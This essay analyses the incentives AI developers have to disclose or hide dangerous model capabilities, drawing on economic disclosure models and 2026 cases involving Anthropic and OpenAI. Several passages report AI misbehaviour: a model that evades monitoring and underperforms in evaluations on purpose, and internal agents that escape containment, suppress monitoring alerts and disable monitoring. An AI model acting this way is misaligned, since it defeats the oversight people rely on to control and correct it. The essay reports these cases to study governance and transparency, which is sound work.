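The original version of this clause mostly gave OpenAI a reason to announce a powerful system rather than hide it. Microsoft's commercial rights would have lapsed once OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain at Microsoft's expense by declaring it, and had an obvious temptation to do so too early. In the comparison, this incentive belongs under A. OpenAI might still have preferred silence if it valued Microsoft's money and cooperation more than its freedom from those rights.

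The October 2025 revision of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft dealt with that temptation. Microsoft (2025) wrote that a panel would verify AGI "once AGI is declared by OpenAI". The panel could therefore reject a premature claim, but on this wording it had no role if OpenAI made no claim. A declaration also mattered less under the revision, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products whether or not OpenAI declared AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would still have ended when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

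Willison and The Verge, a technology news site, both read the April 2026 wording as ending the clause. The companies haven't said so explicitly, but the reading is sensible because the payments and the licence now run to fixed dates. When OpenAI launched Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios put in its headline, the claim probably had no effect on what OpenAI owed Microsoft. In any case, the clause depended on AGI and profits, and a model could pass a capability threshold for hacking or biological weapons without coming near either.

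### The announcements of Mythos Preview and Astra

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it had decided not to sell to the general public. The model could find previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic gave it to a limited number of partners, including organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The company stated in its *System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's abilities and risks, that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction.

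Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. They had seen signs during training that the model would be very capable, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting employees use it widely. Government organisations were among the outside testers, but Anthropic doesn't say when they ran their tests, so the 42 days can't be taken as the time regulators waited.

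The date when internal use of Astra began is not public. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night", after evaluations over the previous few days, that it could not rule out the Critical level. It also said it was pausing internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, so employees must already have been working with the model. The release began 27 days later, on 3 September, so internal use before release lasted longer than that, perhaps by weeks or months.

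OpenAI seems to have told people very quickly once it reached a conclusion, which is the delay that is easiest to measure. But a developer has a good deal of control over when it reaches a conclusion, and a company that ran its hacking tests a month late could still announce the result the next day.

### Whether danger works as advertising

Announcing that a system is dangerous can make its developer look good. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* (2026) presented Astra in its headline as both risky and very good. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported the Critical rating alongside OpenAI's claim to have surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. With hacking, the danger and the selling point are almost the same, because a bank's security team wants to buy the same ability to find flaws that a thief could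 use.

Headlines measure only attention, so they don't show that calling a model dangerous helps sell it. That would take evidence that customers or investors responded differently to a model because its developer called it dangerous. Both developers also made commercial sacrifices. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. A company that only wanted a reputation for building dangerous models could have got one with smaller sacrifices, though a limited release to prominent partners can also be a reasonable sales strategy.

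The advertising value probably depends on the kind of danger. Few customers want a model that can help with biological weapons, and presumably none want one that deceives its supervisors. But advertising can't explain why OpenAI has also published unflattering findings. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

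The difference between the Astra and Medicare cases still fits the idea that developers disclose impressive dangers faster than embarrassing ones. A was much larger for an announcement about Astra's skill than for an email admitting that a model had broken into a government website. But this is one pair of cases at one company, and OpenAI did need some time to check the breach. Regulators should at least not assume that a company that announces a frightening test score will be as prompt about everything else.

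Goodwill and legal cover are less visible benefits of disclosure. When the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic could point out that officials had tested the safeguards and that it had warned at launch that someone would probably find serious jailbreaks eventually. This didn't prevent the suspension, but it made it hard to accuse the company of hiding the general problem.

### The chance and cost of discovery

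News of Mythos leaked 12 days before Anthropic planned to announce it and 30 days after internal use began. Anthropic had left a draft blog post in an unsecured data store that anyone could search. Fortune (2026) reviewed the material and asked the company about it, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing its most capable model yet.

This leak was an accident, but q includes accidents. The more people work with a model or test it from outside, the more ways the news can get out. However, the leaked document was a draft of something Anthropic meant to publish. A leak like that reveals that a model exists and what the company planned to say about it, but not necessarily a bad test result that only a handful of researchers have seen. The Medicare breach was also hard to discover from outside.

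So q may be high for the existence of a major new model but low for a particular finding about it. The value for the finding matters more to a regulator who already assumes that developers have unreleased models.

L is the hardest of the four to estimate, because no AI developer has yet suffered public consequences for proven concealment of a dangerous capability. The lawsuits and official investigations of 2026 mostly concern what the models did. A company could have faced many of them even if it had reported everything promptly, and to that extent they are little help in estimating how much more a company loses by staying silent. Statutory fines add something to L, but a failed stock market listing or another forced shutdown could easily cost more than a fine for a company like Anthropic, which Bove reports investors valued at $965 billion in May.

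### Secrecy as a safety measure

A developer can also claim that it keeps quiet for everyone's benefit, because news of a powerful model encourages theft, helps people misuse the model or makes rivals race to catch up. Each reason is partly true, but whether it justifies silence depends on who would be told.

The first reason for secrecy is that announcing a far better hacking model than anyone else has could help thieves choose a target. But capable spies presumably already assume that frontier developers have unreleased models worth stealing, and secrecy about Mythos lasted only a month. Securing the weights before speaking makes more sense. OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra while it was adding encryption and access controls. A report to a board or regulator can describe test results and safeguards without including the weights or the details of the company's defences.

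A criminal who reads that an unreleased model can find software flaws still can't use the model, so the misuse claim is wrong about news of a capability. Publishing technical details is riskier, because a description of an unfixed flaw can directly help an attacker. During one evaluation, Astra discovered and exploited two unknown flaws. OpenAI told the public that the flaws existed, which revealed the capability, and began reporting the details to the software's maintainers, who could fix them.

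The argument for withholding the model itself is better than the argument for withholding news of it. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training. It argues that a large gap between internal and public models leaves society less able to understand AI and concentrates power in the company with the better system. A developer that disagrees and delays release can still announce the model's abilities without selling access to it, as Anthropic did in April.

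### Racing and what rivals know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) supports the claim about racing with a mathematical model. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system does not cause a disaster.

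A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled an AI race and concluded that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the teams' enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70%. If it chose a higher level, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety and still have some chance of avoiding disaster. Close races are the most dangerous, and teams that know nothing about anyone's capability can't tell when they are in one.

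That conclusion doesn't necessarily favour secrecy, because in the model's safest case teams don't know even their own capability, whereas real developers run tests. If they keep the results private, each team knows only its own capability, and if they publish, every team knows everyone's. In the model with two teams, moving from private to public knowledge can raise or lower the risk. In the table, capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range given.

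| Range of capability | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Publication makes disaster more likely in the first row but less likely in the second, because a leader that can see its rival is far behind no longer skips precautions for fear of a close race.

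The model's assumptions also limit how far it applies to disclosure. It assumes that there is only one winner, that safety always slows a team down, that no regulator can intervene, and that teams can't agree to slow down together. It also treats capability as fixed, which leaves out a further argument for secrecy, that rivals could learn from an announcement how to build a better system. The model gives a developer some reason to be careful about publishing its progress, but not a general case for keeping quiet.

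### Boards and regulators bound to confidentiality

Hardly any of this applies to directors. They don't work for rivals or thieves, and they have a duty to protect the company's secrets. When a model is in widespread internal use, far more people know about it than sit on any board. If a developer trusts its engineers with the model, it can't very plausibly say that it must keep the test results from its directors for safety reasons.

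The decision to tell regulators is harder because officials may share a report with other agencies, lose it to hackers or act on it badly. Anthropic complained that the June order didn't follow a transparent and fair process, and that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Another developer might honestly expect the same treatment and decide to say less. But a developer with a release to protect benefits financially from silence, so it is poorly placed to judge whether its regulator can be trusted. Stix and colleagues propose a narrower channel, in which developers share evaluation results and safety documents with selected employees and the relevant government agencies before using a model internally.

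That would address most of the worries about theft and racing, but it would leave the public dependent on a few officials. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives the example of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see how fast AI is advancing, which contributes to their failure to act effectively.

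## What outsiders can infer from silence

A regulator can draw conclusions from a developer's silence without discovering anything. Comparing the consequences of telling with those of being found out omits this. If an applicant for a driving job leaves the question about past accidents blank, the employer probably won't assume that there were none. Economists have worked out when this kind of suspicion forces everyone to speak. It mostly fails to force disclosure about unreleased AI systems, largely because outsiders don't know what the developer knows.

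### How silence becomes a confession

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can keep quiet about a product but can't lie about it, Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Both found that under certain conditions buyers read silence as bad news, so every seller discloses. Economists call this result unraveling.

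Suppose five developers each have an unreleased system and have measured its safety on a scale from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest). The scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A regulator knows the scores but not which developer has which. Each developer wants the regulator to think its system is as safe as possible, and any developer that speaks has to give its true score.

Suppose five developers have systems with safety scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the regulator knows the scores but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, the regulator can only assume that each system is average, at 0.5. The 0.9 system then looks much less safe than it is, so its developer publishes its score. That lowers the average of the other four to 0.4, which gives the developer with the 0.7 system a reason to publish, and so on.

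| Scores of the silent developers | Regulator's estimate for each | Who gains most by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Nobody |

The last developer gains nothing by publishing, but its silence has already given it away.

If silent developers have different scores, at least one scores above the group's average. Outsiders would judge that developer by the average, so it gains by publishing its score. This lowers the average for those still silent, and the same reasoning then applies to them. Developers who foresee these steps will publish at once, however many systems there are. If this unraveling happened in AI, regulators would need to punish lies but would hardly need to require disclosure.

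### What outsiders would have to know

For unraveling to work, at least four things have to be true:

- Outsiders know that the developer has a system and has measured its safety.
- Outsiders can check a published result at no cost.
- Publishing costs the developer nothing, apart from what people conclude from the result.
- The developer wants to look as safe as possible.

The biggest problem for unreleased AI is that a regulator can't be suspicious of silence about a model it has never heard of. Kwon and Casper see this problem in a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let regulators request a developer's code, data and model weights. To use that power, regulators would already have to know which company to investigate. By now a regulator can reasonably assume that every leading developer has an unreleased model, but it still doesn't know which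 tests the developer has run.

Results are also hard for outsiders to check, because they can't repeat a test on a model they can't use. Even an honest result may not be very reassuring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. If regulators therefore give a good score little weight, the developer with the safest system gains little by publishing its score, and unraveling never starts.

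Developers also don't always want to look safe. When OpenAI warned in August that Astra might be Critical, its tests were unfinished, and a developer that only wanted to look safe could truthfully have given that as a reason to wait. But hacking ability attracts customers, and outsiders were already watching. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) notes that the statement followed a Reuters report that more of OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. The theory works better for dangers that frighten people without impressing them.

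### When publishing is costly

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) shows what happens when publishing harms the firm that publishes by a fixed amount, for example by helping its competitors. Suppose that a system's safety is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that the regulator knows every developer has tested, and that the harm from publishing is c on the same scale.

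Developers with a score below some threshold t stay silent, so the regulator assumes that a silent system is at the average of that group, t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way. Publishing gives it t − c and silence gives it t/2, so

t = 2c

If disclosure has a cost of 0.1, the least safe fifth of developers stay silent. At 0.3, the least safe three-fifths do, and at 0.5 or more nobody has a reason to disclose. Silence is still bad news, but it no longer identifies the worst system. At a cost of 0.1, a silent developer's system could have a safety level anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

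The cost c is narrower than the cost of telling in the earlier comparison, which included delays and extra safeguards. Here, delays and safeguards result from the regulator's low estimate of the system, and c covers only what a developer would incur by telling, whatever its result.

Publishing can do a company more harm when the news is bad. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited that report in the state's lawsuit against the company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also cited OpenAI's published research on how more capable models become harder to supervise. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a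 challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

The suit is mainly about a real attack on another company, and a developer can't expect to escape responsibility by describing its own faults. But other developers can see that OpenAI's candour gave the state material for its case, and some may publish less as a result.

### When nobody knows whether the developer has tested

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) fits unreleased AI best. In his model, publishing is free, but outsiders don't know whether someone has any information to publish. In the AI version, a developer has test results with probability p. Otherwise it has nothing to publish and no way to prove that.

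The developer again publishes only if its result is above a threshold t. The regulator therefore sees two kinds of silent developer:

- Untested: a share 1 − p of all developers, with an average safety of 1/2.
- Tested, with a result below t: a share p × t of all developers, with an average safety of t/2.

The regulator's estimate for a silent system is the weighted average of the two:

[(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

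A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing and by staying silent, so this estimate has to equal t. Rearranging gives

p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

At p = 0.5, for example, √0.5 is about 0.71, so the threshold is (0.71 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.41.

| Probability that the developer has results | Threshold for publishing | Share of developers that are silent | Share of silent developers that are hiding a result |
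|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

A regulator can't assume the worst about a silent developer, because the developer might not have tested its system yet. A developer that has found its system to be dangerous can therefore stay silent and pass as one with no results, which serves it better than disclosing what it found.

Among developers that have tested, those with the most dangerous systems stay silent. A developer whose system has a safety score of 0.05 stays silent until the regulator is about 99.7% sure that it has tested. Published results therefore overstate how safe systems are on average. When the regulator thinks a developer is 50% likely to have tested, published scores average 0.71, while the average for all systems is 0.5.

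A developer's silence does not prove that it is hiding something. If the probability p that a developer has a test result is 0.5, a regulator that accused every silent developer of hiding one would be wrong 71% of the time. At p = 0.99, it would be wrong 10% of the time. Silence is stronger evidence in the second case only because the regulator knows that developers are more likely to have tested.

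Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended the model in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) and showed that the threshold falls as the manager becomes more likely to be informed. This could help explain why bad news arrives late. Suppose a developer finishes its tests early and gets a score of 0.3. While the regulator thinks there's only a 50% chance that the tests are done, the threshold is 0.41, so the developer stays silent. Some months later the regulator is 90% sure they're done, the threshold has fallen to 0.24, and the developer publishes. Outsiders can't tell this developer from one that took months to finish its tests.

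### Proof that testing took place

If a regulator can confirm that a developer has run a test, even without seeing the result, then p, the probability that the developer has run it, becomes 1. The threshold falls to zero, and outsiders can again infer from silence that the result was bad, provided that they can also check what the developer publishes and that publishing has few drawbacks for the developer. A developer can more easily let someone confirm that a biology test took place on 3 March than hand over the model's answers, which might themselves be dangerous.

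Testing by more developers may not reduce hiding much. When the share of developers that have tested (p) is 0.5, 21% of all developers are hiding a result. That rises to 25% at 0.75, is still 22% at 0.9, and falls to 9% only at 0.99. At first, more testing mostly creates more bad results to hide. Outsiders become suspicious enough of silence to force those results out only when nearly every developer has tested.

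A developer with a bad result won't volunteer proof of it. The proof has to come from someone else, such as an outside auditor, or from regular reporting that makes an omission obvious. If a developer reports the same biology test for every model and then leaves it out for the newest, readers know to ask about that test.

### Choosing not to find out

The developer decides which tests to run, so it can choose strategic ignorance, although the discussion so far has treated having results as a matter of luck. Steven Shavell showed in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) that a duty to disclose can weaken a seller's incentive to investigate. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell applied the argument to dangerous products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012).

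In Dye's model, suppose that disclosure is voluntary and that the regulator thinks half of all developers have tested, and therefore rates a silent system at 0.41. A developer that runs a test has a 59% chance of a better result, which it would publish, raising the regulator's estimate to 0.71 on average. If the result is worse, it stays silent and keeps the 0.41 rating. The test is therefore worth 0.59 × 0.29, or about 0.17, and any developer that can run it for less than that will do so. If half of developers can, the regulator is right that half have tested.

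Now suppose the law forces developers to publish every result. Nobody can hide a bad score, so the regulator assumes a silent developer hasn't tested its system and puts that system at 0.5. The average test result is also 0.5, so a developer would pay for a test and gain nothing on average. It therefore doesn't run one. The regulator, which had results for 29% of systems under the voluntary rule, now gets none.

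Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, depending on which of two effects is larger. A duty to disclose lets customers use whatever information companies already have, but a voluntary rule may lead companies to find out more. If a duty to disclose led AI developers to test less, the loss would be serious, because an undiscovered danger could kill people who never bought the product.

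There are two good replies to their argument. The law can require developers to run the test as well as publish the result, or a regulator can get a similar effect by treating untested systems as dangerous. If the regulator put an untested system's safety at 0.2 instead of 0.5, a test would raise that estimate by 0.3 on average, and developers would want to run tests even if they had to publish every result. OpenAI writes that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule that out, as it did with Astra in August. A developer that follows such a rule can't avoid safeguards by leaving its tests unfinished. However, OpenAI applies the rule to itself and decides when it has ruled something out.

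Even when a test is required, a developer can run it badly, by giving the model poor tools or stopping after a few attempts, and then truthfully report a low score. A regulator that checks only whether the test took place will miss this.

Developers need to know what their models can do, whatever the law says about disclosure. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes teams of its strongest models continuously trying to break out of its research sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI has an obvious reason to run that test after the Hugging Face incident. Hacking tests also help developers sell models to security teams.

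This reply is convincing for abilities that are useful or that threaten the developer itself, but weaker where ignorance does the developer little harm. OpenAI's governance framework lists harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run influence operations, as a category of serious risk, but the company says it is still in the early stages of learning how to assess it. It argues that monitoring after release deals with this risk better than testing before release. That may well be right, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether the risk is really that hard to assess or the company just finds it convenient to say so.

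Strategic ignorance is hard to prove even after something goes wrong. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. This would be strategic ignorance if staff saw the signs and chose not to look further, but not if they failed to notice them. According to the complaint, OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, which is consistent with either explanation. The state hasn't had to choose between them yet.

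### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, noticed a gap in what OpenAI had published about Astra. The group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

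OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. It covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Midas Project found that OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any of these categories for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, or Astra in September. The group was most concerned about loss of control. OpenAI had assessed Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category by that name.

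The framework defines three tiers for loss of control:

| Tier | Ability to do complex work | Ability to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes multi-step tasks reliably, but falls short of human experts | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations |
| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably avoids detection in various kinds of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
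| 3 | Beats the best experts at most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control |

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. The replies Forlini quotes don't show whether OpenAI had assigned Astra a tier for loss of control.

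The framework's wording gives OpenAI a partial defence, because it commits the company to less than Forlini describes. Forlini reads it as a commitment to assign each new model a tier in all four categories, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI promises to publish "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but doesn't expressly promise to include the tier numbers. The framework uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", sets none for harmful manipulation, and doesn't list separate safeguards for each tier. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement (a model's ability to help build better AI).

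OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether a model's remaining risks are acceptable. A reader could reasonably expect the published material on Astra to include the outcome of that review.

When OpenAI does not publish a risk tier, outsiders cannot tell from that alone whether it assigned a tier and kept it private, assessed the risk without using the tiers, published the substance of its assessment under other headings, or skipped the assessment.

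OpenAI probably didn't skip the subject altogether, since the Astra system card includes tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions, takes unauthorised actions in realistic work, and can evade monitors, along with evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute. The card's unflattering findings on monitoring and deliberate underperformance seem closer to Tier 2 than Tier 1 for deception, though the published tests don't show whether Astra evades detection "reliably".

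Dye's model therefore explains this silence only in part. A developer hiding a bad tier would be unlikely to publish evidence that let readers guess it. The missing tier matters even less for cyber offence, because the framework describes Tier 3 in almost the same words as the Critical threshold, which OpenAI announced that Astra had met. For loss of control, however, an official tier might still have put OpenAI in a harder position than the raw findings did, because a Tier 3 rating would have required the company to explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

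The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. It argued that OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity without adding the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI disagreed, saying the extra safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, according to the Romanian outlet Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Ambiguous promises make silence harder to interpret, because outsiders can't tell whether the developer owed them a missing document.

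No regulator or court is publicly known to have ruled on either complaint. In February the California Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. On 29 September, two weeks after the allegation about Astra, it served OpenAI with a subpoena, but its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), describes an investigation into incidents caused by the company's operations and models. The lawsuit that followed in November centres on the Hugging Face attack, and the title page of the court complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The Associated Press reported that Bonta also alleges the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company has not been transparent. A lack of transparency is a good reason to demand documents, but outsiders can't infer from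 it what the documents contain.

OpenAI has since published a worse rating in a closely related area, AI self-improvement, which is the only part of loss of control for which the governance framework's tiers are not exploratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two new models. The company determined that one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was its first externally released model to reach the High threshold for self-improvement. In a mostly critical review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi gave OpenAI credit for "admitting this rather than dodging".

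This makes it less likely that OpenAI left out Astra's tier in September to hide bad news about control. A more ordinary explanation is that it wrote one framework for regulators and kept using another to run the company. That could still breach SB 53, and OpenAI could have cleared up much of the confusion by telling Forlini whether a tier existed.

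## When executives tell the board, and when they do not

A manager can gain by staying silent even when the silence hurts the company. The news usually starts with one person, who has a bonus, some shares and a reputation to think about. Comparing what the developer loses by telling with what it loses by staying silent leaves out that person's incentives.

Suppose a company expects a net loss of $300 million if it reports a bad test result and $400 million if it hides it, so it should report. But the manager in charge of the model gets a $2 million bonus if it launches this year, and reporting would delay the launch into next year. If he says nothing, there is a 40% chance that someone finds out and he loses his job, which he values at $3 million. Silence costs him $1.2 million on average, while reporting costs him $2 million, so he keeps quiet and leaves the company $100 million worse off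 on average.

Owning shares can also discourage a manager from disclosing a result. A manager who plans to sell some next month cares about next month's price, even if early disclosure would make the company more valuable in three years. He may also stay quiet because he told colleagues that the model was safe, or because he expects to be working somewhere else by the time anyone finds the result.

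Chief executives have private interests too. In the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyers pointed to the company's dealings with firms in which Sam Altman has a financial stake, including the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Holdings like these could give an executive a reason to dislike a pause in training, because it would reduce OpenAI's need for chips and electricity. No public evidence shows that these holdings have influenced a safety decision.

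### Paying for bad news

One remedy is to pay people for warnings. The economists Levitt and Snyder worked out the cost of doing so in *Is no news bad news?* (1997).

In a simple version of their model, a project earns the company $30 million if it succeeds and loses $30 million if it fails. Partway through, the manager privately learns the probability of success. Working hard makes a high probability more likely, but it costs him the equivalent of $0.5 million, and the directors can't see whether he did it. They would like to cancel any project with less than a 50% chance of success.

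If the company pays an executive only for success, he will never warn the board, because even a 20% chance of a bonus is better than nothing. The company therefore has to pay for warnings as well. But if it pays him too much when a project is cancelled, he has less reason to work hard.

The table applies Levitt and Snyder's formulas to this example, in millions of dollars. If the manager coasts, every probability of success is equally likely. If he works hard, the chance that the probability of success is below x is x², so the probability of success averages two-thirds. He gets no bonus if he lets a project continue and it fails.

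| What the company does | Bonus for success | Payment for a warning that stops the project | Expected profit after pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays a flat wage, accepts coasting and cancels below 50% | 0 | 0 | 7.50 |
| Never cancels | 3.0 | None | 8.00 |
| Cancels below 50% | 6.0 | 3.0 | 8.25 |
| Cancels below 36% | 4.3 | 1.5 | 9.12 |

The last policy is the best. A manager who sees a 20% chance of success can expect about $0.9 million if he keeps quiet and $1.5 million if he gives a warning, so he gives the warning. At a 36% chance, the two amounts are equal.

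This policy requires the directors to promise to let projects with a 36% to 50% chance of success continue, even though a project with a 45% chance loses $3 million on average. They make this promise because nobody learns how a cancelled project would have ended, so cancelling removes evidence about how hard the manager worked. The more projects the directors cancel, the larger the success bonus they need to keep him working.

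Directors may find this promise hard to keep once they've heard the bad news. If the manager expects them to break it, the company earns $8.25 million, as under the third policy. That is slightly better than never cancelling, but Levitt and Snyder show that in other cases directors who can't commit do better by not asking for warnings.

An AI developer shouldn't copy the promise. The model includes only the company's losses, and if a project's failure could harm thousands of strangers, it would be reckless to let the project continue in order to keep a manager motivated. The company should pay the larger bonuses and cancel more projects. The advice on pay is more useful. A manager who gives an early warning should end up better off than one who says nothing and then fails, but worse off than one who succeeds.

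Someone paid a flat wage loses no pay by reporting a bad result, which is why Levitt and Snyder consider independent auditors valuable. A developer can't easily pay everyone this way without reducing their effort, but it could avoid giving launch bonuses to the people who run its safety tests.

### Why a strict board may hear less

Even a chief executive who receives every warning has to decide what to tell the directors. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) start from the fact that directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice, but the directors can also interfere more effectively.

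Suppose good advice is worth $10 million to a chief executive, and launching a model the way he wants is worth $40 million to him. A board that knows little overrules him 5% of the time. A fully informed board overrules him 20% of the time if it is friendly and 50% if it is strict.

| | Added chance of being overruled if he tells | Cost to him | Value of advice | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
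| Friendly board | 15 points | $6 million | $10 million | Tells |
| Strict board | 45 points | $18 million | $10 million | Keeps quiet |

The strict board ends up overruling him 5% of the time and the friendly board 20%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can be best.

The conclusion depends on the chief executive controlling what the directors hear. If the directors can question the testers themselves, a board loses much less by being strict. A friendly board also has to be willing to stop a launch sometimes, or there is little point in telling it anything.

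Later work narrows this result. According to *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?* (Adams and Ferreira, 2009), owning shares makes a chief executive more open with the board because he gains from better decisions, while private benefits such as status make him less open because he has more to lose from being overruled. *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016) finds that a somewhat friendly board is best when the chief executive knows much more than the directors and the directors can't bind themselves in advance. If they can, a somewhat antagonistic board is better.

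The chief executive of a frontier AI developer knows much more than most of its directors. A strict board therefore probably needs fixed rules, because it may otherwise hear very little. For example, the rules could require that the board see every test result above a certain level and that particular results lead to particular responses.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The best-documented dispute of this kind began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman. The directors announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and four days later the company agreed to take him back. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

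One of them, Helen Toner, has since given examples. In May 2024 she said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, that Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. She repeated the claim about ChatGPT in testimony in 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

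OpenAI has a reasonable explanation for not telling its board about ChatGPT before releasing it. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, wrote in The Economist that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. If Altman saw it as a minor release, he may not have realised that the directors would want to know. A board should still hear about a new product before the public does, but OpenAI was not hiding a dangerous capability in this case.

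The complaint about safety processes is more relevant here. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release. In late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, according to a March 2025 report by Keach Hagey in the Wall Street Journal. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one.

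Hagey also reported that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the model's release, without the safety board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors learned of this when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

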